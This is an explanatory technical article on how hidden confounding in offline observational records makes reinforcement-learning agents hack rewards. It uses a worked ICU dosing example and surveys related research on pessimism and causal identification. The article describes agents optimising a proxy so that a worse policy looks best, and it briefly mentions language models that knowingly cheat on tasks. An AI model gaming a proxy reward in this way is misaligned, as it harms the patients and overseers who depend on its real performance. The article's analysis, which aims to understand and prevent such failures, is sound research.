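# Reward hacking through spurious correlations when agents learn offline from observational data

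## Background: rewards, records and spurious signals

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to choose actions that earn a high numerical score, the reward. Designers can rarely measure exactly what they want, so the reward is usually based on a proxy, such as thirty-day survival for health or clicks for usefulness. Reward hacking occurs when an agent scores well on the proxy but does badly on the real goal. Most of the famous cases come from agents that find a loophole while practising in a game or simulator. An agent that learns only from old records, such as treatment histories, can fail in the same way if an unrecorded factor influenced both people's actions and the outcomes.

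### An agent on a hospital ward

Suppose a hospital wants software that advises on the dose of a drug in intensive care. Every few hours the software reads the patient's *state* $s$: blood pressure, laboratory values, age, other drugs. It then picks an *action* $a$, the dose. Its *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the rule that turns states into actions, or into probabilities of actions. After each dose comes a *reward* $R(s,a)$, perhaps a point for stable blood pressure and a large penalty if the patient dies. The agent's target is the *return*, the sum of rewards over the whole stay, in which a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, write the expected return as

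$$J(\pi, R) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ rescales the sum into an average of $R$ over the state-action pairs that the policy visits, each weighted by its discounted frequency. These weights are the policy's occupancy measure, $\mu_\pi$. A new policy changes which pairs enter the average, so a reward function that is accurate on the pairs doctors produce may be inaccurate on those the software would produce.

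### Learning from records

In the textbook setting, an agent learns dosing by trying a dose, seeing what follows and adjusting, which no hospital would allow. Offline learning instead trains a policy from a fixed set of past records, with no chance to try actions. *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Gupta, Rudner and colleagues, 2023) represents these records as a list of transitions $(s, a, r, s')$, each made up of a state, the action, the reward and the next state. The behaviour policy is the rule that chose the actions in the records. In a hospital, it is how the doctors collectively tend to choose doses. Nobody knows this policy exactly, and it can depend on things the database doesn't record, such as how frail the patient looked.

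The usual worry about offline learning is coverage. Many algorithms learn a value function $Q(s,a)$, the expected return from giving dose $a$ in state $s$ and making good decisions afterwards. Where doctors never gave a dose, its estimated value is a guess, and an algorithm that picks the dose with the highest value will tend to pick one whose value is overestimated. Gupta and colleagues describe how maximizing over actions then carries the error back into the values of earlier states. The common remedy is pessimism, which means lowering the estimated values of actions that are rare in the records. Theorists also often assume *overlap*, meaning that every action occurs with positive probability in every relevant situation.

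Even with good overlap, estimates of an action's effect can be wrong. A hospital may hold ten thousand records of a dose, covering every kind of patient its database distinguishes, but the dose will look more effective than it is if doctors reserved it for patients who were going to recover anyway. This problem can arise in observational data because people or systems chose the actions for reasons that may be related to the outcome. Experimental data avoids it by assigning actions at random.

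In causal inference, $P(\text{recovery} \mid \text{dose})$ is the recovery rate among patients who happened to get the dose, and $P(\text{recovery} \mid do(\text{dose}))$ is the rate if someone sets the dose from outside. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) explains that the $do$ operation deletes every arrow leading into the variable in a diagram of causes. Randomising the dose removes those influences in practice. Deployment does too, because the software then sets the dose and the doctors' private reasons no longer affect it. The agent needs the second rate, but the records directly supply only the first.

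### Where spurious correlations come from

A confounder is a variable that influences both the action taken and the outcome, so the two can be correlated even if neither causes the other. Suppose doctors avoid giving frail patients a high dose for fear of side effects, and frail patients also die more often. The high dose will appear to save lives even if it does nothing. An analyst can compare equally frail patients if the database records frailty; otherwise, the confounder is hidden. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that many machine-learning papers use "confounder" for the misleading feature itself. In the causal sense, frailty is the confounder and the high dose is the spurious signal, meaning a feature or action that predicts reward in the records but does not produce the true goal when the agent brings it about.

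Selection into the records can create a correlation between two things that have no common cause. Suppose a ward admits people who are gravely ill or who need a drug that only this ward may give. The two conditions could be unrelated in the town as a whole. Among the admitted, everyone off the drug is gravely ill, while many of those on it came only for the drug, so the drug looks protective. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* calls such correlations sampling-induced and separates them from world-induced ones, which exist in the whole population. Its example of a sampling-induced correlation is a photographer's signature that happens to appear only on the pictures of waterbirds.

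The survey's scheme does not include correlations that arise by chance. In a sample of forty patients, for example, those in odd-numbered beds may well do better. That correlation will disappear with more records from the same source, but one produced by a common cause or a selection rule will remain, and a larger database will only make the biased estimate more precise.

A signal can also mislead without confounding. If $A$ causes $B$, then $B$ predicts $A$, but setting $B$ does not change $A$. For example, patients who recover stop needing oxygen, but taking oxygen away does not make patients recover. Even a perfect correlation can be spurious. Whether a signal misleads depends on the task. An insurer who only wants to forecast deaths can safely use the dose as a sign of frailty, but an agent that sets the dose cannot.

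### A definition of reward hacking

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that a useful definition of reward hacking should exclude rewards that were never sensible stand-ins for the true reward $R$. An agent that maximises $-R$ will do terribly on $R$, but nobody would call that hacking. The definition should also specify how bad the result has to be, because a mediocre outcome is not obviously a hack. They meet both conditions by fixing a base policy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, use the clearer name "reference policy", written $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

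A proxy reward $\tilde R$, the quantity that training maximises, is *$r$-correlated* with the true reward $R$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}}\left[\frac{\tilde R - J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, \tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} \cdot \frac{R - J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, R)}{\sigma_R}\right] = r > 0,$$

where the $\sigma$ terms are standard deviations under the reference policy. This is the ordinary correlation coefficient, computed over the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy $\pi$ optimised for $\tilde R$ has $J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, R)$. If an optimal policy for $\tilde R$ falls below that line, the proxy is *hackable*. The two rewards may differ without limit in places the reference policy never visits.

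One of the paper's test cases uses a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes. The true reward measured the patient's health, while the proxy prioritised saving money on insulin. The two were correlated under the base policy. A policy trained on the proxy without any restraint reached a median true reward of about −599,000, compared with −72,600 for the base policy and −43,400 for a policy trained on the true reward. This agent trained in the simulator on a hand-written proxy, so the result illustrates the definition but is not evidence about learning from records.

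The behaviour policy is the natural reference for an agent that learns from records. The records are a sample of what that policy did, and they are the only place to check the correlation. It is also the policy that the software would replace, so a hospital should keep its doctors if the software does worse than they do.

There is a further reason, which is less comfortable. A reward model (a learned function that predicts reward) that fits the records will nearly always pass the correlation test. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if its mean squared error against the true reward, over the reference policy's behaviour, is at most $\epsilon$ times the variance of that reward, then $r \ge 1 - \epsilon$. With a hidden confounder a small error is no longer assured, but a short calculation shows that the correlation stays positive. Count the hidden frailty $u$ as part of the full state, so that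 the true reward is $R(s,u,a)$, and let the model learn the average outcome for each recorded state and dose, $\tilde R(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s,a]$. In the records the covariance of $\tilde R$ and $R$ then equals the variance of $\tilde R$, which gives

$$r = \sigma_{\tilde R} / \sigma_R .$$

This is positive whenever the model has any predictive power. A confounded reward model therefore qualifies as a proxy, and its correlation with recorded outcomes cannot reveal that it is confounded. The fault appears only when a new policy chooses doses without regard to $u$. By then, the model may rank a dose that doctors reserved for sturdy patients above one that saves more lives.

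Laidlaw and colleagues do not apply the definition to offline learning. They describe offline learning and reward hacking as fundamentally different problems, because the first suffers from poor coverage and the second from a misspecified reward. With hidden confounding, however, offline learning can also have a misspecified reward, since the reward fitted to the records can be wrong even when they cover every dose in every recorded state.

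An earlier definition has no reference policy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if some pair of policies exists that they rank in opposite orders:

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Suppose a robot should clean three rooms of equal worth. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom equally is unhackable, as long as the robot cleans each room fully or not at all. The paper proves that when the policy set includes all policies, including randomised ones, two reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is indifferent between all policies. Finite sets of policies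 allow other unhackable pairs, under a condition on the policies' visit frequencies that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later had to add.

Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and note that a hackable reward is far from guaranteed to be hacked. This strictness is a practical drawback for learned rewards. Almost any reward fitted to data will misrank some pair of policies, so the label "hackable" would not distinguish dangerous reward models from harmless ones.

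### Is this only estimation error?

A statistician might object that this problem is already called confounding bias. They might add that "hacking" suggests intent, when the agent is only following a biased estimate.

Some recent work treats awareness as central. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) examines the written reasoning of language models for signs that they know they are cheating, and counts repeated use of the same trick as further evidence of intent. A post on the forum LessWrong, *confusion around the term reward hacking*, argues that the term covers two phenomena. In the first, training reinforces unwanted behaviour that scores well under the reward function. In the second, a model cheats on a task given in its instructions. A confounded dosing agent is a case of the first, a concept that has never involved intent. *Countdown-Code* (2026), an experimental study of reward hacking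 in language models, attributes the behaviour to structural incentives, in that the model optimises exactly what its designers mistakenly asked for.

The objection is right about the cause, but it leaves out how optimisation interacts with the error. An analyst who estimates the value of one fixed policy from confounded records gets a wrong number, which may be too high or too low. An algorithm that searches thousands of policies for the highest estimate will favour policies whose value the error inflates. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a related result about errors in a learned model of how states follow one another. It calls such a model exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from reality, and proves that every such case can be restated as a hackable pair of reward functions, though the converse is false. The theorem doesn't show how often such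 errors occur, but it weakens the case for treating estimation error and reward hacking as separate subjects.

The correlated-proxies definition requires a positive correlation under the behaviour policy, optimisation of the proxy, and a true return below that of the behaviour policy. It does not require awareness, a bug in the scoring code or a dose that no doctor ever gave. It also excludes some real harm. Software misled by a confounder is not reward hacking if it still does slightly better than the doctors, even if it forgoes most of the benefit that an unconfounded learner could have found. If the doctors performed poorly, software can more easily exceed their return and so fall outside the definition.

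### Two neighbouring failures

Causal confusion originally referred to a problem in imitation learning, where an agent copies an expert's actions without using a reward. In the standard example, from de Haan and colleagues, a network learns to drive from images that include the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. In their experiments with the video game Pong, a policy that could also see the previous action predicted the expert's held-out moves better but played worse. The error in these cases is about why the expert acted, whereas in reward hacking it is about what the action achieves. Gupta and colleagues apply the term to offline reinforcement learning, where an agent may credit a reward to an event that merely coincided with it. In their test cases, a few rare records show one without the other, and training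 more often on those records helps. If the correlation comes from a hidden confounder, the data may contain no such records.

Goal misgeneralisation differs from reward hacking in that the training reward is correct rather than a faulty proxy. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a platform game in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents still ran skilfully to the end and generally ignored it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, stress that the feedback was correct throughout training and that the failure appears when the situation changes but the agent stays competent. This distinction is less clear offline, because each recorded outcome may be accurate and the error enters only when an algorithm fits a reward or value function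 to the outcomes. Training then maximises the fitted function, which makes it the proxy. That proxy can fail on the same ward with the same kinds of patients, when the only change is who chooses the dose.

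## How a hidden common cause makes a worse policy look best

A ward with one treatment and one decision is enough to show the failure in numbers. Half of its patients are severely ill and half mildly ill. Clinicians treat 90% of the severe patients and 10% of the mild ones. Mild patients survive with probability 0.92 on the treatment and 0.90 off it, while for severe patients the figures are 0.50 and 0.40. The treatment therefore helps both groups. The database holds each patient's treatment and outcome, but not severity. For 1,000 patients, the expected counts are:

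| | Treated | of whom survived | Untreated | of whom survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 450 | 225 | 50 | 20 |
| Mild | 50 | 46 | 450 | 405 |
| All (the only row in the database) | 500 | 271 | 500 | 425 |

In the bottom row, survival is 271/500 = 0.542 for treated patients and 425/500 = 0.85 for untreated ones. An algorithm that picks the action with the higher average reward will withhold treatment from everyone and predict a survival rate of 0.85. Once the software takes over, however, the untreated patients are the whole ward rather than the mostly mild group in the records, so survival is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.65. The clinicians achieved 0.696, and treating everyone would achieve 0.71. The policy with the highest estimated survival is therefore the worst one available, because the treatment helps both groups.

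This is reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it, with the clinicians' policy as the reference. The proxy reward for each action is its average recorded outcome, 0.542 or 0.85. Its correlation with a patient's true chance of survival, $\sigma_{\tilde R}/\sigma_R$, is 0.154/0.207, or about 0.74. Its correlation with the recorded outcomes, which are all 0 or 1, is about 0.33. The policy that maximises the proxy has a true return of 0.65, which is below the clinicians' 0.696. Poor coverage did not cause this, since half of the patients received each action.

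The clinicians' preference need not be this strong. If they treat a fraction $p$ of severe patients and $1-p$ of mild ones, survival in the records is $0.92 - 0.42p$ for the treated and $0.40 + 0.50p$ for the untreated. Untreated survival is higher once $p$ passes 0.565. Clinicians who treated 57% of severe patients and 43% of mild ones would hardly seem to be selecting, but withholding treatment would still look better in a large enough database from their ward. Such a slight preference is enough because the treatment raises survival by only 0.06 on average.

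### The gap between seeing an action and setting it

In terms of average reward, the learner estimates the observational expectation $\mathbb{E}[R \mid s,a]$ but needs the interventional expectation $\mathbb{E}[R \mid s, do(a)]$. Let $u$ be a hidden variable whose value is already fixed when the clinician acts, such as severity. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid s,a] = \sum_u P(u \mid s,a)\,R(s,u,a),$$

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid s,do(a)] = \sum_u P(u \mid s)\,R(s,u,a).$$

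The factor $R(s,u,a)$ is the same in both lines, because a severe patient responds to the drug in the same way whoever chose it. Only the mix of patients differs. Subtracting the second line from the first gives the gap:

$$\sum_u \big[P(u \mid s,a) - P(u \mid s)\big]\,R(s,u,a).$$

The bracket is the difference between the hidden variable's distribution among patients who got the action and its distribution among all patients in that state. On the ward, severe patients make up 90% of the treated but 50% of all patients. The gap for treatment is 0.4 × 0.50 − 0.4 × 0.92 = −0.168, so its true value of 0.71 appears as 0.542. The gap for withholding is 0.4 × 0.90 − 0.4 × 0.40 = +0.20, so its true value of 0.65 appears as 0.85. Treatment therefore looks worse than withholding by 0.308, when it is actually better by 0.06.

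The gap vanishes if the behaviour policy ignores $u$ or if $u$ has no effect on the outcome. Its sign depends on whom the clinicians select. In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) describe a case where the gap has the opposite sign. Farmers tended to put pesticide on their best land, which made the pesticide look more effective than it was. They say this case led the statistician Ronald Fisher to randomised trials. Choosing the action by coin toss makes $P(u \mid s,a)$ equal to $P(u \mid s)$, even if nobody knows what $u$ is.

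More data does not narrow the gap, because the gap does not depend on the number of records. Increasing the number of patients from 1,000 to a million reduces the standard error of the 0.85 estimate from about 0.016 to about 0.0005. The software will still obtain only 0.65, which is then about 400 standard errors below the estimate.

Confounded records can be worse than no records. Bareinboim and colleagues simulated a two-armed bandit, which is a repeated choice between two actions with no state. The true average rewards were 0.4 and 0.3, but a hidden confounder made them appear as 0 and 0.375. They gave a standard exploration algorithm 5,000 of these records before letting it experiment. Its bias towards the worse action lasted through all 10,000 trials. Without the records, the same algorithm identified the better action after a few trials. The records did harm because the algorithm counted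 each one as if it were one of its own experiments.

### What changes when the database records severity

When the records include severity, the learner can compare patients of the same severity. Treatment does better among both severe patients (0.50 to 0.40) and mild ones (0.92 to 0.90), so the learner treats everyone. Weighting these rates by the ward's actual mix of patients gives the correct overall rates of 0.71 with treatment and 0.65 without. This is the interventional formula above, with every term now available in the records.

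A rough measure of severity may not be enough. Suppose the database holds a score that labels 90% of patients correctly, while the clinicians go by true severity. Survival among patients labelled severe is 0.505 with treatment and 0.65 without, and among those labelled mild it is 0.71 with treatment and 0.894 without, so the learner still withholds treatment from everyone. With a 99% accurate score, it would treat the patients labelled severe but still withhold treatment from those labelled mild, for whom the real benefit is only about 0.02. Survival under that policy would be about 0.70, slightly above the clinicians' rate, so the policy would be a missed opportunity rather than reward hacking.

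Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals*, argue that in very large databases the hidden confounders are likely to carry less information than the recorded ones. In lung cancer prevention, for instance, it is hard to imagine a hidden variable that matters more than smoking. They use this argument to justify limiting the possible confounding, while still taking it seriously. The ward example shows why they should, since the difference between the actions is often small and even weak remaining confounding can be large relative to it. Their example is a published model of type 2 diabetes whose state is a single blood-sugar measure. The model leaves out kidney function, which affects patients' later health and, under clinical guidelines, the choice of treatment.

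The bias can be removed without recording severity if the database records everything the clinicians acted on. If they decided from a chart alone, the choice of treatment is unrelated to severity among patients with the same chart, so comparing those patients removes the bias. Bareinboim and colleagues extend this to sequences of decisions with the sequential backdoor criterion. The criterion can hold even when a hidden variable influences the action, provided that the recorded history blocks every non-causal link between action and reward. Recorded histories often fail to do this. In *Causal Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Observational Data*, Zhu, Yu and Zhang (2022) describe a driver who can judge from the weather whether the road is slippery, while the sensors collecting the training data cannot detect this.

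Adjustment also needs overlap, meaning both treated and untreated patients, within each level of severity. Suppose the clinicians had treated every severe patient and no mild ones. The database would then have no survival rates for untreated severe patients or treated mild patients, and any estimate of them would depend on a model's extrapolation. If severity is also hidden, nobody can see this gap in the data, because half the patients were treated and half were not, so overlap in the recorded variables looks perfect.

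### Many decisions in a row

Most reinforcement learning concerns sequences of decisions, and the standard model is the Markov decision process, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. The usual equations for it do not distinguish observing an action from setting one. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, observes that reinforcement learning researchers have traditionally owned the simulator that generates their data, whereas economists have had to work with choices that other people made for their own reasons. This history helps explain why the equations lack the distinction, since hidden confounding does not arise when an agent sets its own actions.

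A *confounded Markov decision process* adds the hidden variable. In the version of Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, nature draws a hidden noise $u_t$ at each step, and three functions then produce the record:

$$a_t = f_A(s_t,u_t), \qquad r_t = f_R(s_t,a_t,u_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = f_S(s_t,a_t,u_t).$$

The same noise $u_t$ affects the action, the reward and the next state. Deployment replaces the action function $f_A$ with a policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ that does not take $u_t$ as an input, and leaves the reward and next-state functions unchanged.

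Value-based algorithms work backwards through time with the Bellman equation. It defines the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s,do(a)] + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,do(a))\,V(s'), \qquad V(s') = \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

An algorithm that fits confounded records uses $\mathbb{E}[R \mid s,a]$ and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ instead. If $\hat Q$ and $\hat V$ are the values it arrives at, the error $\hat Q(s,a) - Q(s,a)$ is

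$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[R \mid s,a] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid s,do(a)]}_{\text{reward}} + \gamma \underbrace{\sum_{s'}\big[P(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,do(a))\big]V(s')}_{\text{where the action leads}} + \gamma \underbrace{\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\big[\hat V(s') - V(s')\big]}_{\text{errors at later states}}.$$

The first term is the gap from the one-step case. The second is the same kind of gap in the prediction of the next state. The third carries an error at a late state back to every earlier action that leads to that state.

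Suppose a patient goes through five crises like the one on the ward, with severity drawn afresh each time, and the only reward is one point for surviving all five. The reward is always correct, since it depends only on whether the patient is alive at the end. But the learner overestimates the chance that an untreated patient survives from one crisis to the next. At the last crisis it values withholding treatment at 0.85 instead of 0.65. One crisis earlier, it values withholding at 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72 instead of 0.42. At the first crisis its estimate is 0.44, while the true value is 0.12. The clinicians' policy would achieve 0.16, and treating every time would achieve 0.18. The learner's estimate for withholding is 1.3 times the true value with one crisis and 3.8 times with five.

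Fresh noise at each step is a favourable assumption. Bruns-Smith and Zhou call a hidden confounder memoryless if, given the current recorded state, it is independent of everything that came before. An ordinary Markov decision process on the recorded states then exists, and its expectations satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}[f \mid s,do(a)] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{records}}\left[\frac{\pi_b(a \mid s)}{\pi_b(a \mid s,u)}\, f \;\Big|\; s,a\right]$$

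for any function $f$ of the state, action and next state, where $\pi_b$ is the behaviour policy. The fraction gives more weight to a record if the hidden variable made its action unlikely. On the ward, a treated mild patient gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and a treated severe patient 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56, which restores the correct 0.71. But nobody can compute these weights from the records, because the denominator depends on $u$.

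Frailty and poverty usually last a whole hospital stay. Unless the recorded state closely tracks such a factor, the factor is not memoryless, and the bias it causes can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, show that even a little confounding at every decision can heavily bias estimates of a policy's value. They add that in many practical settings a hidden factor mainly affects one decision in the sequence, which makes the problem more manageable.

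An agent that learns a simulator from the records and plans inside it makes the same error, because the simulator reproduces $P(s' \mid s,a)$. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, call this kind of model learning "fundamentally inconsistent". In statistics, an inconsistent estimate does not approach the true value as the amount of data grows.

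The direction of the error depends on who produced the records. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data*, describe a robot learning to walk down a hallway. When the robot is unstable, hidden noise determines whether a small or a big step will steady it. At the start of the hallway, the best achievable return is 5.5 from a stable position and 5.0 from an unstable one, so stability is worth having. One demonstrator knows the noise and always takes the right step. From its records, standard methods estimate both values at 10, which makes stability look worthless. A second demonstrator always takes the wrong step when unstable. Its records lead to estimates of −42 for stable and −23 for unstable, which make stability look harmful even though the robot and the hallway are the same in both data sets.

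*Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* includes a larger test with the video game Pong. The demonstrator sees the whole board, but the learner cannot see the opponent. The demonstrator tends to aim for the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner, so central shots look better than they are. Standard deep Q-learning agents trained on records of the demonstrator's play never found an effective policy. An agent that practised in the game with the opponent hidden, without using the records, also failed to find one, so the hidden opponent may explain the failure just as well as the confounding does.

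### Two wards with identical records

A cleverer algorithm cannot solve the problem from the same records. In a hypothetical second ward, all patients are equally ill and the clinicians toss a coin to decide whom to treat. Treatment there lowers survival from 0.85 to 0.542, yet the ward's database has exactly the same distribution of treatments and outcomes as the first ward's. Withholding treatment from everyone would raise survival from 0.696 to 0.85 on the second ward but lower it to 0.65 on the first. Because the records are consistent with either ward, an algorithm that uses only the records cannot reliably choose the best policy on both.

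Bareinboim and colleagues define the effect of a policy as identifiable under a set of assumptions if any two models that satisfy the assumptions and generate the same records also give the same effect. The two wards satisfy the assumptions and generate the same records but give different effects, so the effect is not identifiable. The records don't contain the information needed to tell which ward produced them, and more patients or computing power would not supply it. Nor would a bigger network, a different loss function or an auxiliary objective computed from the same records, though any of these might change the chosen policy and might by luck improve it on one ward.

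*Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (Pace, Yèche and colleagues, 2024) splits the variance of an estimated value into parts due to randomness in the environment, limited data, and disagreement among the models that fit the records. The paper calls the last part "delphic" uncertainty, and it remains even in a deterministic environment with infinite data. If the two wards are equally plausible, the value of withholding treatment is either 0.65 or 0.85, with a standard deviation of 0.10 however many patients the database holds.

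Even when the records cannot identify a policy's value, they still confine it to a range, which worst-case methods use. Outside knowledge can narrow that range. A doctor who knows that colleagues reserve the treatment for the sickest patients can rule out the second ward. More generally, *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) states that evaluating or learning a policy from such data requires additional causal assumptions or auxiliary variables.

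One such assumption concerns how the treatment works. Suppose it affects survival only by changing a recorded blood marker $m$, and severity influences the marker only through the choice of treatment. An analyst can then estimate the treatment's effect on the marker, estimate the marker's effect on survival by comparing patients who had the same treatment, and combine the two. This is the front-door formula, which Bareinboim and colleagues present for the single-decision case:

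$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid do(a)] = \sum_m P(m \mid a) \sum_{a'} \mathbb{E}[R \mid m,a']\,P(a').$$

We can estimate every term on the right from the records, even though they don't include severity. But the formula assumes that the drug acts only through the marker. If the drug also acted in another way, the answer would be wrong, and we could not detect the error from these three recorded variables alone.

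## What offline algorithms do with the error, and how offline scoring can miss it

On the ward, the learner compared two actions with 500 records of each, so chance played almost no part in its mistake. Most problems have many more actions, some of them rarely tried. An algorithm that looks for the highest estimate will then also favour actions whose recorded results were good by chance. The standard defence against such chance errors does little about confounding.

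### How a search for the best action enlarges errors

Suppose doctors can choose among 25 dose combinations. Fifteen are common, with a thousand patients each and a survival rate of 70%. The other ten are rare, with three patients each and a true survival rate of 50%. The chance that all three patients survived is 1 in 8 for each rare combination, but the chance that this happened for at least one of the ten is 74%. If that happens, the learner estimates that combination's survival rate at 100% and recommends it to everyone. This is called maximisation bias. The highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high, even if each estimate is right on average.

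The error grows over long sequences of decisions because each estimate builds on the estimate for the best next action, which is called bootstrapping. If picking the highest estimate adds an error $b$ at every step, the errors add up to $b + \gamma b + \gamma^2 b + \dots = b/(1-\gamma)$, or $100b$ when $\gamma$ is 0.99. An agent that could try the overvalued dose would see patients die and lower its estimate, but an offline agent can't try it.

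*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) reports a related failure in an algorithm that learned from the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The algorithm chose doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, which raise blood pressure. It tended to recommend minimal treatment for the patients with the worst organ failure. Doctors had treated most of these patients aggressively and many died anyway, so the records contained many deaths after aggressive treatment and almost no cases that could count against minimal treatment.

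Practising in a simulator does not help if the simulator is learned from the same records. In *Sepsis World Model*, Kiani, Wang and Xu (2019) trained networks on hospital data to predict a sepsis patient's next state, the end of the stay, and death or discharge, then trained an agent on the simulated patients. When the reward depended only on the final outcome, the agent settled on roughly one action and its simulated stays were very short. Penalising strong doses did not make its treatments as varied as those of real doctors. Rewarding improvements in organ function along the way made its actions more realistic, but the stays were still too short.

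A later review, *Towards Effective Patient Simulators* by Liventsev, Härmä and Petković (2021), attributes the result to treatments that appeared only a few times in the data and always ended well. In the simulator, these became "silver bullets" that guaranteed recovery. This explanation is plausible, but Kiani and colleagues only suspected such overfitting and did not test for it. Doctors may also have reserved some rare treatments for patients who were likely to recover, in which case the good outcomes would reflect confounding rather than luck. The simulator's outcome model was about 87% accurate, but common treatments dominate that average, so the model could still be wrong about rare ones. Researchers still train agents in simulators learned from patient data. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026), for example, uses one learned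 from 20,092 intensive-care stays.

### Pessimism as a defence against luck

*Spurious Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary society. People start life in a good or a bad state, and good deeds always raise the chance of ending in a good one. Most people behave well, but in a limited sample a few behave badly and still end in a good state. A robot that maximises return without considering uncertainty can easily learn to behave badly, even though the reward is measured perfectly. More records would correct this mistake, but not if inherited wealth led people both to behave badly and to end in a good state.

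The paper's method, SCORE, rests on a formula for how far a learned policy $\hat\pi$ falls short of the optimal policy $\pi^*$. Let $\iota(s,a)$ be the true value of one bootstrapping step (reward plus discounted next value) minus the value computed from the records. It is negative where the records make an action look too good. The shortfall is

$$\underbrace{-\sum_t \gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\iota(s_t,a_t)]}_{\text{spurious correlation}} + \underbrace{\sum_t \gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\iota(s_t,a_t)]}_{\text{intrinsic uncertainty}} + \text{optimisation error}.$$

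The first term grows because the algorithm chose $\hat\pi$ using the records that contain the errors, so $\hat\pi$ tends to visit places where $\iota$ is negative. The optimal policy does not depend on the records, so this selection does not affect the second term. The third term is zero or negative if $\hat\pi$ always takes the action with the highest estimate.

Pessimism addresses the first term by subtracting a penalty $U(s,a)$ from each estimate. If $U$ is at least as large as the error everywhere, then $0 \le \iota \le 2U$, and the first term can no longer add to the shortfall. The remaining shortfall is at most $2\sum_t \gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U(s_t,a_t)]$, which is small if the records cover what the optimal policy would do. SCORE trains five value networks and uses their disagreement as the penalty. Early in training, when this disagreement is unreliable, it also keeps the policy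 close to the recorded actions.

Deng and colleagues tested SCORE on 15 data sets of simulated robots from D4RL, a standard collection for offline learning. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert, SCORE averaged 77.0, compared with 70.5 for conservative Q-learning (CQL), a popular pessimistic algorithm, and 76.6 for a rival that also penalises disagreement. The lead over the rival is within the noise, though SCORE trained about three times as fast. Removing the penalty made training less stable on one data set, severely reduced performance on another, and inflated value estimates on both. These results are good evidence that pessimism counters chance errors, but they don't show whether it counters hidden confounding, because in these simulators the recorded state and action fully determine what happens next.

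### Why a common, confounded action survives

Penalties based on the amount of data account for chance errors, which shrink as records accumulate, but not for bias from confounding. Five networks trained on the first ward's records would give nearly the same inflated estimate, 0.85, for withholding treatment. A penalty proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of records of an action, would lower the estimates for both actions equally, since each has 500 records. Other measures of unfamiliarity, such as a network's error in reconstructing an action from its compressed form, also miss this bias.

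CQL works slightly differently. In its usual form it adds this term to the ordinary training loss:

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big),$$

where both averages run over the records and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The first part penalises high values for any action, and the second gives some of this back to actions that doctors actually took. On the ward, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and half the squared error as the ordinary loss, the estimate for withholding falls from 0.85 to 0.80 and the estimate for treatment rises from 0.542 to 0.59. A larger $\alpha$ brings them closer together but never reverses their order, so the learner still withholds treatment from everyone.

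*Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) calls the assumption of no hidden confounding "orthogonal" to the coverage problem that CQL addresses. Pace and colleagues note that many offline methods address errors from finite data but overlook hidden confounding.

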